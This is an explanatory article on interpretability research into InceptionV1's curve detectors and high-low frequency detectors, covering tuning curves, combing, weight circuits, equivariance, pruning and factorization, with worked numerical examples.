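|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Concentric curves and combed edges | One range of orientations, with a weaker response 180° away |
| mixed3a | Single curves | One range, again with a response 180° away |
| mixed3b | The ten curve neurons, including 3b:379 | One range each, with no response 180° away |
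| mixed4a | Several, mostly tied to particular objects | Can include extra orientations, as in 4a:406 |

The concentric-curve neurons in conv2d2 respond to several small curves nested inside one another, with the same orientation and increasing radii. The researchers believe these neurons help later ones tolerate a wide range of radii. This is plausible, since each neuron already responds to more than one radius. Combed-edge neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers counted them as curve detectors because they also respond to curves.

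The researchers called the weaker response on the opposite side an echo. An arch and a bowl are the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Both are horizontal in the middle, but they bend in opposite directions. A neuron that responds strongly to arches and weakly to bowls has only partly separated the direction of the line from the direction of the bend.

In mixed3b the echoes are gone. Photographs of curves far from 3b:379's preferred orientation even produce its most negative pre-activations. The mixed3a neurons that feed into it still have echoes, so the connections between the two layers must remove them. *Structuring Sparsity* instead treats responses that repeat every 180 degrees as part of a code for orientation that many neurons share.

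The curve neurons in mixed4a are harder to describe. Neuron 4a:406 looks like it detects upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers decided it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Many of the layer's curve neurons are in its 5×5 branch, which seems to specialise in three-dimensional shape.

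All three of 4a:406's responses probably have one explanation, but drawn arcs alone would have suggested an impure curve detector. The researchers used this neuron as an example of how subjective these descriptions can be. In most of the network, abstract shapes and real objects are separate kinds of feature, but in mixed4a they overlap, so researchers have to choose a label.

### Gaps in the mixed3b family

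The radial tuning curves for mixed3b show that the ten curve neurons are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. The rotated photographs had not made this obvious. Gorton's plots also show gaps, at orientations where no curve neuron responds, and *Structuring Sparsity* describes the neurons' coverage as coarse.

This seems to conflict with Olah and colleagues' claim that the family covers the full 360 degrees. Part of the explanation is that mixed3b also has "double curve" detectors, such as 3b:359, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. The researchers said these neurons help fill the gaps.

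Double curve detectors only partly substitute for pure curve detectors. The output of 3b:359 doesn't distinguish between its two curves, so a later neuron would need information from elsewhere in the layer to separate them. The claim that the ten neurons form a family is only loosely true. They respond to rotated versions of the same shape, but they don't cover every orientation equally well, and some of the missing coverage comes from neurons that would fail the test of purity. Gorton suspected that double curve detectors are a case of superposition.

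This suggests that a complete account of curves in mixed3b must include more than the ten neurons with the cleanest responses, though it doesn't cast doubt on what 3b:379 detects.

### Combing

Feature visualizations of curve neurons unexpectedly show short lines crossing the curve's edge at right angles, both inside and outside the curve. The researchers called this combing. Olah and colleagues describe it as a slight extra excitation from perpendicular lines, which adds to the response to the curve.

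The researchers observed combing in curve detectors from many networks besides InceptionV1, including some trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. It also occurs in line detectors and in nearly every shape detector built from lines. There is weak evidence for something similar in a macaque's visual cortex.

The researchers considered several explanations and did not clearly favour any of them. One is that man-made round objects often have lines that meet their edge at right angles, as wheels do with their spokes and clock faces with their minute marks. Another is that combing helps the network use curve detectors to recognise fur. This would fit ImageNet, which has many breeds of dog, but it fits networks trained on scenes less well.

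A third possibility is that 3b:379 responds best when the orientation changes sharply between the curve and its surroundings, since curves at very different orientations inhibit it the most. Lines at right angles to the curve would then provide more contrast than a plain background.

The fourth explanation is that combing is a side effect of how the network is built. A line or curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture such as stripes. It can do this by responding less when other lines run parallel to the main one. A direct negative weight from parallel-line detectors would have this effect, but the inhibition would keep growing as the stripes became stronger.

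The network could limit the inhibition by using an intermediate neuron. Lines perpendicular to the orientation of an edge detector in conv2d1 inhibit it, so lines parallel to the curve inhibit a detector for edges perpendicular to the curve. Suppose this detector normally has an activation of 10 and excites the curve neuron with a weight of 1. Parallel stripes can reduce the detector's activation to zero, which lowers the curve neuron's pre-activation by 10. ReLU keeps the detector's activation from going below zero, so stripes of any strength can lower the pre-activation by at most 10 through this route.

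The drawback of this arrangement is that real perpendicular lines raise the intermediate neuron's activation and so excite the curve neuron, as seen in combing. The arrangement would also explain why combing affects line detectors and appears in networks trained on different photographs. But the mechanism works only if the intermediate neuron is active enough without perpendicular lines for its activity to fall. The researchers proposed it as a possibility and had not demonstrated it.

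Combing also appeared when the researchers built a prototype that used attribution to curve neurons to trace the curves in photographs. It picked out lines and curves clearly, but unwanted short strokes stuck out from the traced edges. The researchers thought they could probably remove these strokes by editing the weights that feed the curve neurons. They expected algorithms designed for tracing curves to do better than the prototype.

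## How the weights build a curve neuron

So far the evidence has come from showing images to curve neurons and recording their responses. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues instead read the weights leading to the ten curve neurons of mixed3b. They worked out an algorithm from these weights, then tested their interpretation by writing a network by hand that follows it. The circuit runs through five layers and has around 50,000 parameters.

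### From stripes to arcs

| Layer | What forms there | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | Pixels |
| conv2d1 | Crude line and edge detectors that respond whichever side is dark | Gabor filters of one orientation |
| conv2d2 | Lines and tiny curves | Crude lines and edges |
| mixed3a | Early curves and longer lines | Lines and tiny curves |
| mixed3b | Curve neurons | Early curves and lines |

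From conv2d2 onwards, each step follows a similar pattern. At each point along its preferred shape, a neuron has positive weights from earlier neurons that match the shape's direction there. A neuron for horizontal lines has a row of positive weights from neurons that respond to horizontal edges, so a long horizontal edge excites it more than a speck that matches only one position in the row. An arc changes direction along its length, so a neuron for an arc that bulges upwards has positive weights from neurons for rising lines on the left, horizontal lines at the top and falling lines on the right.

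Colour enters the circuit through the line neurons. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes early neurons that respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. A line neuron has positive weights from the neurons whose colour boundary runs along the line, whatever the two hues are, and negative weights from those whose boundary crosses it. This would explain the curve neurons' slight preference for different colours on the two sides of a curve.

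### Tangents along an arc

The final step, from mixed3a to mixed3b, uses 5×5 filters, so the weights from one early curve neuron to one curve neuron form a grid of 25 numbers. Olah and colleagues found that when both neurons prefer about the same orientation, the positive weights trace the curve that the later neuron detects, with zeros or small negative weights around them. They interpret this as a test for a "tangent curve" at each point, a small curve that runs in the same direction as the large one there. When the two neurons prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

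A small example shows how the two kinds of grid work together. Suppose a curve neuron detects arches and has only two inputs, an early arch neuron and an early bowl neuron. Its bias is −5 and its weights are

$$W_{\text{arch}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&2&2&2&0\\2&0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{bowl}}=-W_{\text{arch}}$$

Real mixed3a neurons have an echo, a weak response to the opposite curve, so the early neurons here have one too. Each neuron's activation is 4 at any position containing a piece of its preferred curve, 2 at a piece of a horizontal line, and 1 at a piece of the opposite curve.

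| Drawing | From early arch neuron | From early bowl neuron | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch along the positive weights | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 | 5 × (−2) × 1 = −10 | 25 | 25 |
| Short piece of that arch, at one position | 2 × 4 = 8 | (−2) × 1 = −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line along the second row | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 3 × (−2) × 2 = −12 | −5 | 0 |
| Bowl with its bottom in the second row and its ends in the first | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 3 × (−2) × 4 = −24 | −23 | 0 |

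The full arch activates the neuron 25 times as strongly as the short piece, because its five matching tangents add up while the bias is subtracted only once. The straight line excites both early neurons equally, so their contributions cancel. Without the negative weights, the four activations would be 35, 3, 7 and 1. The neuron would respond to the line, and the echo from mixed3a would remain as a weak response to the bowl. This kind of inhibition can therefore explain why the echoes disappear in mixed3b.

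The example leaves out line neurons, which also excite real curve neurons and probably contribute to their partial response to straight edges. Its arc also bends more sharply than the arcs that excite real curve neurons most strongly.

If the early neuron's orientation differs slightly from the later one's, the positive weights between them are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two align better, as the tangent account predicts. For example, an early neuron for arches tilted to the left matches one flank of an upright arch better than the other.

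### What the inhibition does

In the example, the early bowl neuron lowers the pre-activation for a bowl by 24, but it lowers the activation only from 1 to 0 because ReLU sets negative values to 0. Later layers receive the same 0 whether the pre-activation is slightly or very negative, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned the negative weights in order to make the pre-activation very negative.

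Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, argue that inhibition should be studied in images that excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time, since those are the images where inhibition changes the output. Their main case study was the curve neuron 3b:379. For each image, they multiplied each activation in the preceding layer by its gradient, which measures how much the curve neuron's pre-activation would change if that activation rose slightly. They added up the positive products to get $E^+$ and the sizes of the negative ones to get $E^-$. The difference $E^+-E^-$ closely matched the neuron's pre-activation.

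In ImageNet photographs, patches of uniform colour gave values near zero for both sums. Curves at the preferred orientation gave a high $E^+$ and opposing curves a high $E^-$, as expected from the weights. Some photographs with high values for both had a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another, which fits the circuit well. In the others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different neurons, and these cases were harder to interpret.

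Superposition could also produce the second kind of image, which is a reason for caution. Hamblin and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 intermediate neurons, each number affected only its own output. With fewer, the numbers had to share neurons, and unrelated numbers excited and inhibited an output at the same time. The inhibition was useful only for cancelling interference that the sharing had caused.

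This problem seems to be smaller in early layers. For 20 random neurons from each of several layers of InceptionV1, the researchers found the images with the largest total excitation and inhibition. In deep layers, different neurons tended to have the same images, as expected if shared neurons spread interference widely. The overlap was much smaller in early layers. This makes it more likely that the inhibition of 3b:379 is mostly about curves, although it doesn't test that neuron directly.

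### Weights across a bottleneck

The 5×5 grids in these diagrams don't exist as such in InceptionV1. They come from multiplying together the 1×1 and 5×5 convolutions of mixed3b's 5×5 branch. In the design published by Szegedy and colleagues, the first convolution reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32, and the second produces the branch's 96 neurons. The product is

$$W_{k,c}(i,j)=\sum_{r=1}^{32} v_{k,r}(i,j)\,u_{r,c}$$

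Here $u_{r,c}$ is the 1×1 weight from mixed3a neuron $c$ to intermediate channel $r$, and $v_{k,r}(i,j)$ is the 5×5 weight from that channel to curve neuron $k$ at filter position $(i,j)$. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) calls such products expanded weights. In practice the researchers usually compute them as gradients, after removing each non-linear step or replacing it with the closest linear one. They skip the intermediate channels because these are harder to interpret than the neurons in the wide layer before them. The narrow layer has to fit a lot of information into few channels, so its channels are often polysemantic.

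This calculation ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions, which can make a large difference. Suppose an intermediate channel has a weight of +1 from an early curve neuron, −1 from a texture neuron, and +2 to the curve neuron. The expanded weights are then +2 for the early curve neuron and −2 for the texture neuron. If the early curve neuron has an activation of 3 and the texture neuron 10, the expanded weights give a contribution of 6 − 20 = −14. In the real network, the intermediate channel receives 3 − 10 = −7, which ReLU sets to zero, so the contribution is zero. Through this channel, the texture neuron can cancel the early curve neuron's excitation, but it can't inhibit the curve neuron.

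Expanded weights can also hide a connection completely. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of a texture neuron that excites later object-boundary neurons in some contexts and inhibits them in others. Over two layers, these opposite effects cancel in the expanded weight, so the neurons appear unconnected. The arc patterns in the curve circuit are too orderly to be an accident of the calculation, but individual values are less reliable, particularly small ones.

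The bottleneck probably creates some of those small values. A curve neuron has 6,400 expanded weights, but at each of 25 positions it can only mix the same 32 intermediate channels in different proportions. If it uses a channel for its early curves, it also gets weights from everything else that channel carries.

All 96 neurons in the branch, including the curve neurons, share these channels. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) examined how related neurons are grouped in one branch of a network. According to a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, all 30 curve-related features of mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, one of four. The branch contains a fifth of the layer's neurons, so an even spread would have put about six there.

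Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop during training causes this. Once the shared channels carry some information about curves, other neurons in the branch can learn to detect curves more easily, which makes that information more useful for the channels to carry. A simpler explanation is that the branch has the largest filters in the layer, and large arcs need large filters. Both explanations could be true. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) revisits the question using a method that finds features instead of single neurons. It also reports superposition across layers, which diagrams of one layer's connections to the next might not show.

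### Weights that rotate

If you turn the arch neuron's grid a quarter turn clockwise, the positive weights run down the right side and bulge to the right. This is the grid you would expect between an early neuron and a later neuron that both prefer curves bulging to the right. InceptionV1's learned weights come close to this symmetry, and the researchers call such a circuit equivariant.

For the responses, equivariance means that $f(gx)=g\,f(x)$. In this case $f(x)$ lists the ten curve neurons' activations at one position. On the left, $g$ rotates the image around that position, and on the right it moves each activation along to the neuron for the next orientation. For the weights, the corresponding condition is

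$$W_{a\to b}(p)=W_{Ta\to Tb}(Rp)$$

where $T$ replaces each neuron with the family member at the rotated orientation, and $R$ rotates the filter position $p$ around the centre. What matters is the angle between the two neurons' orientations, since both turn together.

Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four late curve neurons, each 90 degrees from the next. Of the 16 grids between them, the four that connect neurons of the same orientation are excitatory and the other 12 are inhibitory. If the symmetry were exact, four grids, one for each possible angle between an early and a late neuron, would be enough to work out all 16. For ten early and ten late neurons at equal spacing, ten grids would determine all 100. Without this reduction, it would be very hard for a person to understand the whole circuit.

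The researchers chose these neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example shows the symmetry at its best. The tuning curves showed gaps in the full family. Ten evenly spaced neurons would also be 36 degrees apart, and a square grid doesn't map exactly onto itself when rotated by that angle. Olah and colleagues warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or an exception the others lack. An account of 3b:379 is therefore a good first guess about the other nine neurons, but each of them still needs checking.

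The researchers also tested compulsory symmetry by training a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was "abysmal" because nobody had tuned it, but the layer corresponding to mixed3b still learned curve detectors. Since the design guaranteed the rotated copies, the useful result is that the network learned to detect curves, as the researchers had predicted.

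In the next layer, mixed4a, a neuron for large circles combines curve neurons of different orientations, each contributing where its curve would lie on the circle. This makes the circle neuron invariant to rotation. Earlier layers combine smaller curves into smaller circles in the same way. Olah and colleagues count the connections from curve neurons to later neurons as separate evidence that the curve neurons detect curves, because those later neurons respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This is fairly good evidence, since a neuron that mostly detected a texture would be of little use for assembling a circle.

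### A network written by hand

Researchers reading an algorithm from weights can easily see what they hope to find. To check their reading, the researchers tried a clean-room reimplementation, which in software engineering means rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. In his talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah presents this as one way researchers can know they aren't fooling themselves. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors, without training or copying values from InceptionV1.

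The symmetry reduces this work because a rule such as "positive weights along the tangent, negative weights for the opposite orientation" can generate the grids for every member of a family. The same rule applies at several steps, with lines and early curves as inputs and larger curves as outputs.

Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks the same drawn curves. The hand-written neurons approximated the ones in InceptionV1 over a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

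The reimplementation is a demanding test of whether the explanation is complete enough to run, because a vague account of tangents and opposing curves would not have told the programmer which numbers to write down. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this particular algorithm comes from the arc patterns in its own weights. The match in behaviour can't show this, since many different algorithms can detect curves, and a conventional edge-tracing program might produce similar tuning curves. The reimplementation does show that weights like these are sufficient to detect drawn curves.

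The simplified algorithm's poorer performance with colours and textures suggests that it omits connections that help the original neurons detect curves in photographs. Some of these may be the connections that the researchers have identified from colour-contrast neurons to line neurons. Others may be among the many small weights that they haven't explained.

### The remaining small weights

Olah and colleagues say that curve neurons have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. They found nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of firing. The researchers generally studied the largest connections first, and *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much the rest matter.

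The size of individual weights doesn't determine whether the small ones can be ignored. Suppose a curve neuron has 200 large weights of size 1 and 6,200 small ones of size 0.05, half of them positive. If all its inputs have an activation of 1, the positive and negative contributions of the small weights cancel. If each sign were random instead, their total would typically be only about 4 in either direction, since $0.05\times\sqrt{6200}\approx 3.9$. But a texture that activated only the 3,100 inputs with positive small weights, each at 1, would contribute 155, which is comparable to what the large weights can contribute.

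Since feature visualization produces curves every time, the small weights probably don't combine to make 3b:379 respond to some texture as strongly as to a curve. Weaker effects of these weights might account for part of the 45% of the neuron's output that came from images labelled as having no curve.

A better test would be to change the weights and see whether the neuron behaves as the explanation predicts. The researchers did this for a different circuit. When they removed a neuron for right-facing animal heads and necks, Olah reports, the network misclassified animals facing right. For the curve circuit, the equivalent test would be to set the small weights to zero and compare the neuron's responses to photographs before and after. Little change would mean that the small weights are unimportant for those photographs, while a large change would mean that the algorithm is a good description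 of how the neuron handles drawings but an incomplete one for ordinary images.

*Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, proposes a stricter version called causal scrubbing. This method replaces activations inside the network with activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter, then checks whether the output stays the same. One of the listed problems is to apply causal scrubbing to the curve algorithm, and according to the list, adapting the method to images would take significant conceptual work.

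### Removing connections automatically

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies leaving weights out of a circuit diagram, and measured how much of a neuron's behaviour remains without them. Their method scores each kernel, the grid of weights from one channel to another, by how much it contributes to a chosen neuron's response. It keeps the highest-scoring kernels and removes the rest without retraining. They then correlated the pruned neuron's responses to 2,000 ImageNet photographs with its original responses.

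They tested 60 neurons in each of several networks, including an Inception model, and found that much smaller circuits often reproduced the neurons' responses well. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, they pruned the circuit for each of the 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers. In a version trained to favour sparse weights, every neuron's responses kept a correlation above 0.99 with the originals after half of the kernels were removed. When a fifth of the kernels or fewer remained, the results varied widely between neurons. One AlexNet neuron's responses still closely matched the originals with 13 of its 12,864 kernels. Its feature visualization looked complicated, but the circuit mostly detected a magenta dot.

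These results make it plausible that a curve neuron could lose most of its small weights without much effect, but they vary too widely to assume this is true of 3b:379. Even a correlation of 0.99 leaves about 2% of the variance unexplained, which might come from large errors on a few unusual photographs.

AlexNet also has a neuron for concentric circles, which is a closer comparison to the curve circuit. The researchers drew 90-degree arcs of different sizes and rotations, chose one that excited the neuron, and kept only the kernels most important for that arc. The pruned neuron still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation but lost its response to other rotations. Pruning for a second arc at a different rotation gave the same result, and the two sets of kernels overlapped by less than 10%. Right-angled corners inhibited the neuron, again through largely separate kernels for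 different rotations.

Some of this separation is built into the method, which favours the kernels that matter for the chosen arc. But the method didn't require the pruned neuron to keep responding to arcs of different sizes while it stopped responding to other rotations. This fits the idea that networks detect circles by combining separate detectors for arcs of each orientation. The inhibition by corners also shows how a network could distinguish round shapes from angular ones.

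Later methods try to find circuits with less human guidance. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls manual weight analysis impractical for large models. An earlier, partly automatic method started from a few example images and traced connections by multiplying activations by gradients, but it merged everything into one circuit. The method in *Granular Concept Circuits* searches for a separate circuit for each concept. In vision transformers, a different kind of network, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found circuits that combine lines at different angles into curve detectors.

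Automatic methods still have to deal with weights that connect features for no useful reason. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such weights, which may be by-products of superposition. When two features share neurons, a weight that is useful for one can also connect the other to something unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly now regard this as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one example. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reported the same difficulty even in a single-layer language model, where it was unclear which weights improved the predictions and which were noise that the model tolerated.

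In the curve circuit, an unexplained weight could help with real photographs, or it could be a side effect of sharing neurons or bottleneck channels. A side effect can still change what the neuron does. For example, an unrelated texture might slightly excite 3b:379 even if that response doesn't help the network.

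## What high-low frequency detectors respond to and how they are built

High-low frequency detectors are a harder test of the methods used to study curve detectors, because the researchers had not expected such neurons to exist. Anyone reading the weights of a curve neuron has a good idea of what to look for, since neuroscientists had already found cells for curves in animals' visual cortex and it is easy to imagine building a curve from short edges.

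Olah and colleagues found fifteen high-low frequency detectors among the 256 neurons of mixed3a while sorting InceptionV1's early layers into groups. The neurons confused them at first, but they later described them as simple and elegant. They also saw them as a possible small success for some researchers' idea that interpretability will give people better concepts for thinking about the world. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives a more practical reason to study them. Nobody had guessed that this feature existed, and the circuits approach would be much less useful if it worked only for features people would have guessed.

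Entezari and Bair (2019) reported similar "blur-contrast boundary" units in AlexNet in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, less than three months before Olah and colleagues first described high-low frequency detectors. They were following up a discovery that some neurons in the visual cortex of macaques respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones.

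### What makes the neurons fire

Feature visualizations of these neurons all have a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other, with the line between them at a different angle for each neuron. When the researchers added the diversity term for neuron 3a:136, the details varied but every image kept the contrast in frequency. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but the researchers thought these were probably outside the part of the image that really affects the neuron. They were reasonably confident that a second kind of stimulus would have shown up if there were one, although they could have missed a weaker one, as with the curve neurons.

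Many different scenes in photographs make 3a:136 fire. Often a textured object is in focus in front of a blurred background. The crops that activate it most include the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a ThinkPad laptop. Others have no blurred background, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

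The photographs show only what activates 3a:136 most strongly, so they give little evidence about its weak responses, which is where the curve neuron 3b:379 looked least pure. A hand-labelled sample covered the full range of 3b:379's activations, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* has no equivalent for 3a:136.

For a more controlled test, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse one in the other, and rotated them. They didn't know how different the two frequencies had to be, so they also varied the ratio between them. This also let them check whether the results for orientation held at more than one ratio.

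Each neuron clearly preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full 360 degrees. The range is 360 degrees because a half turn moves the fine texture from one side to the other. A plain line looks the same after a half turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees. The fifteen neurons are spaced 24 degrees apart on average, compared with 36 degrees for the ten curve neurons in mixed3b.

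The difference between the two sides of these images matters. Entezari and Bair began with a test that blurred everything equally. They showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur and looked for units that preferred an intermediate level. Under their stricter rule, a unit's average response at its best level of blur had to exceed every response to the sharp shapes and the most blurred ones. Seven of the 256 units in the second layer passed, and only one of these preferred a boundary between blur and texture.

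Entezari and Bair then looked at the photographs that most excited and most suppressed each of the 256 units. They judged by eye that 36 units responded mainly to such boundaries and another 16 did so as a secondary preference. The test with blurred shapes had missed nearly all of these units. Blurring the whole image may hardly change the total response of a unit that prefers blur in one half of its receptive field and sharp detail in the other, because it raises the response from the first half and lowers the response from the second.

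### Edges, object boundaries and uniform textures

An edge detector responds to a change in brightness, but the average brightness can be the same on both sides of a change in texture. Take a row of twelve pixels with these values:

$$0,\;10,\;0,\;10,\;0,\;10,\;5,\;5,\;5,\;5,\;5,\;5$$

Suppose the left half of an image patch is striped and the right half is flat, and both have an average brightness of 5. A filter that subtracts the average of one half from the average of the other gives zero, so it misses the boundary.

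Finding the boundary takes two steps. You first measure how much each pixel differs from its neighbour, ignoring whether the change is up or down. This gives 10 throughout the left half and 0 throughout the right half. You then compare the two halves, which differ by 10. The first step has to ignore the sign because the rises of +10 and the falls of −10 would otherwise largely cancel. In InceptionV1, some conv2d1 neurons ignore the sign by combining a Gabor filter with its negative, which works because of ReLU.

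Vision scientists call boundaries like this one second-order, meaning that something other than brightness defines them. Entezari and Bair connected their AlexNet units to research on second-order boundaries and predicted that similar neurons could exist in the visual cortex.

High-low frequency detectors are less distinct from edge detectors in practice, because a single sharp edge also contains high spatial frequencies. The drawn images all had repeating patterns, so they don't show how strongly the detectors would respond to one sharp edge beside a smooth area.

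High-low frequency detectors also differ from object-boundary detectors. 3a:136 fires at the change between the metal casing and the screen of an MP3 player, even though both are parts of one object. Two smooth objects can meet without any change in frequency. A change in texture is a clue that one object may have ended, and some neurons in mixed3b combine it with other clues.

Some neurons respond to one frequency wherever it appears in their receptive field. AlexNet's unit 118, for example, responded most strongly to patches that were blurry all over, and regular fine texture suppressed it the most. A unit like this can't detect where a texture stops, because it responds to a blurred area the same way whatever lies beyond it. But a high-low frequency detector could be built from neurons like these.

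### Two ways to give a neuron an orientation

Entezari and Bair left the circuits behind their units as an open question. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives two possible explanations for where the orientation of the InceptionV1 neurons comes from.

A detector in mixed3a could inherit its orientation from the layer before it, conv2d2, if that layer already had neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse texture in a particular direction. In the extreme case, the mixed3a neuron would copy one of them. Otherwise it would refine them, as the later curve neurons refine the early ones.

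Alternatively, the detector's own weights could create the orientation. Conv2d2 would then need only unoriented neurons, some for fine texture and some for coarse texture, and the detector would respond to each kind of texture in a different part of its receptive field.

The two explanations predict different weights:

| | Inherited orientation | Created orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to detectors with different orientations | Different neurons | The same neurons |
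| Weights from one strong input | Positive along the boundary | Positive on one side and negative on the other |
| What changes from one detector to the next | Both the inputs and the weights | Only the layout of the weights |

Most of the strong inputs to neuron 3a:110 fall into two groups. One group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors have the same arrangement turned to different angles. To the researchers' surprise, the two groups contained the same conv2d2 neurons for every detector. One group appears to detect fine textures in general, and the other coarse ones.

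This is what you would expect if the weights create the orientation. Olah and colleagues cite the circuit as an example of the simplest way to build a rotating family. The inputs have no orientation, so only the weights have to rotate, whereas in the curve circuit the inputs change as well.

The columns of the 3×3 filters often have weights in the proportions 1, 2, 1. This resembles the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images. A small example with these proportions shows how the circuit works. Suppose a detector for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right has one high-frequency input and one low-frequency input, a bias of −4, and the weights

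$$W_{\text{high}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{low}}=-W_{\text{high}}$$

Each input has an activation of 3 wherever its kind of texture is present and 0 elsewhere.

| Image | From high-frequency input | From low-frequency input | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine everywhere | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
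| Coarse everywhere | 0 | 12 − 12 = 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Coarse left, fine right | −12 | −12 | −28 | 0 |
| Fine left, blank right | 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The detector does not respond to a texture that fills its whole receptive field, because the excitation on one side and the inhibition on the other cancel. It acts as an edge filter for texture instead of brightness. Rotating both grids by 90 degrees gives a detector for fine texture above and coarse texture below, or the reverse, with the same inputs.

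The strongly negative value for the reversed image has a counterpart in AlexNet. The photographs that most excited its unit 41 had a blurry or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and those that most suppressed it had the reverse. Entezari and Bair added that brightness may also affect this unit, since the preferred patches tended to get darker in the same direction.

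The last row of the table assumes that a blank area doesn't activate the low-frequency input. The detector still fires because nothing inhibits it on the right, but less than it would for coarse texture. Real low-frequency neurons may respond to blank areas too. Entezari and Bair found an AlexNet unit that prefers blank regions, which they noted are hard to distinguish from blur.

### A neuron that could have supplied the orientation

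Conv2d2 has at least one oriented texture neuron, neuron 181. It is a texture contrast detector that appears to have its own spatial structure. A high-low frequency detector could inherit its orientation from a neuron like this one.

If 3a:70 used conv2d2:181's sensitivity to contrast, its weights from that neuron should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the boundary between the two textures would run. Instead, they follow the pattern for high-frequency inputs, with excitation on one side and inhibition on the other. The researchers suggested that conv2d2:181 may respond more strongly to fine patterns overall, and that 3a:70 uses this response rather than the sensitivity to contrast.

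This is stronger evidence than another typical input would be, because conv2d2:181 was a likely source of inherited orientation. But the weights may have a slight positive bias overall, so the detectors could still inherit a small part of their orientation. Most of the argument is also based on the largest weights, and a few oriented neurons could contribute through smaller ones. The safest conclusion is that the detectors create most of their orientation themselves.

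### Splitting the weights into factors

The researchers had found the two groups by looking at diagrams. To check that the groups were real and to describe the circuit more simply, they used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization.

You start by writing the weights as a matrix $W$. Each column stands for one conv2d2 neuron, and each row stands for one position in the filter of one high-low frequency detector. You then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $W$:

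$$W\approx SC,\qquad C\geq 0$$

Each row of $C$ describes one factor by listing how much each conv2d2 neuron contributes to it. The matching column of $S$ gives the weight of that factor at each position in each detector's filter. The entries of $C$ can't be negative, but those of $S$ can, because a factor may excite a detector at one position and inhibit it at another.

Non-negative matrix factorization was originally a method for data without negative numbers. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) extended it to data with mixed signs by requiring only one of the two factor matrices to be non-negative. This form is needed here because weights can be positive or negative.

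Factoring the weights can greatly reduce the number of values. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows the result for six detectors, which have 54 × 192 = 10,368 weights with 3×3 filters and 192 conv2d2 neurons. With two factors, $S$ has 54 × 2 values and $C$ has 2 × 192, for a total of 492.

A case with one detector, two positions and four input neurons shows what the restriction on $C$ does. The rows below are the left and right positions. The first two columns are neurons for fine texture, and the last two are for coarse texture.

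$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-2&-1\\-2&-1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is the first multiplied by −1, so this matrix has rank one. This means that a single factor can reproduce it exactly if all signs are allowed:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is correct but hard to interpret, because its one factor is "fine minus coarse". A feature visualization of this factor would excite the fine-texture neurons and suppress the coarse-texture neurons, so you would see a fine pattern and might not learn that coarse texture also plays a part.

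Now require $C$ to be non-negative. A non-negative entry can make a column of $S$ larger or smaller, but it can't reverse its sign. The fine-texture neurons have a positive weight on the left and a negative one on the right, while the coarse-texture neurons have the opposite, so one factor can't serve both groups. The best single factor leaves half of the sum of squared weights unexplained. Two factors reproduce the matrix exactly:

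$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of $C$ now contains only fine-texture neurons and the bottom row only coarse-texture ones, although the method received no labels identifying the two types.

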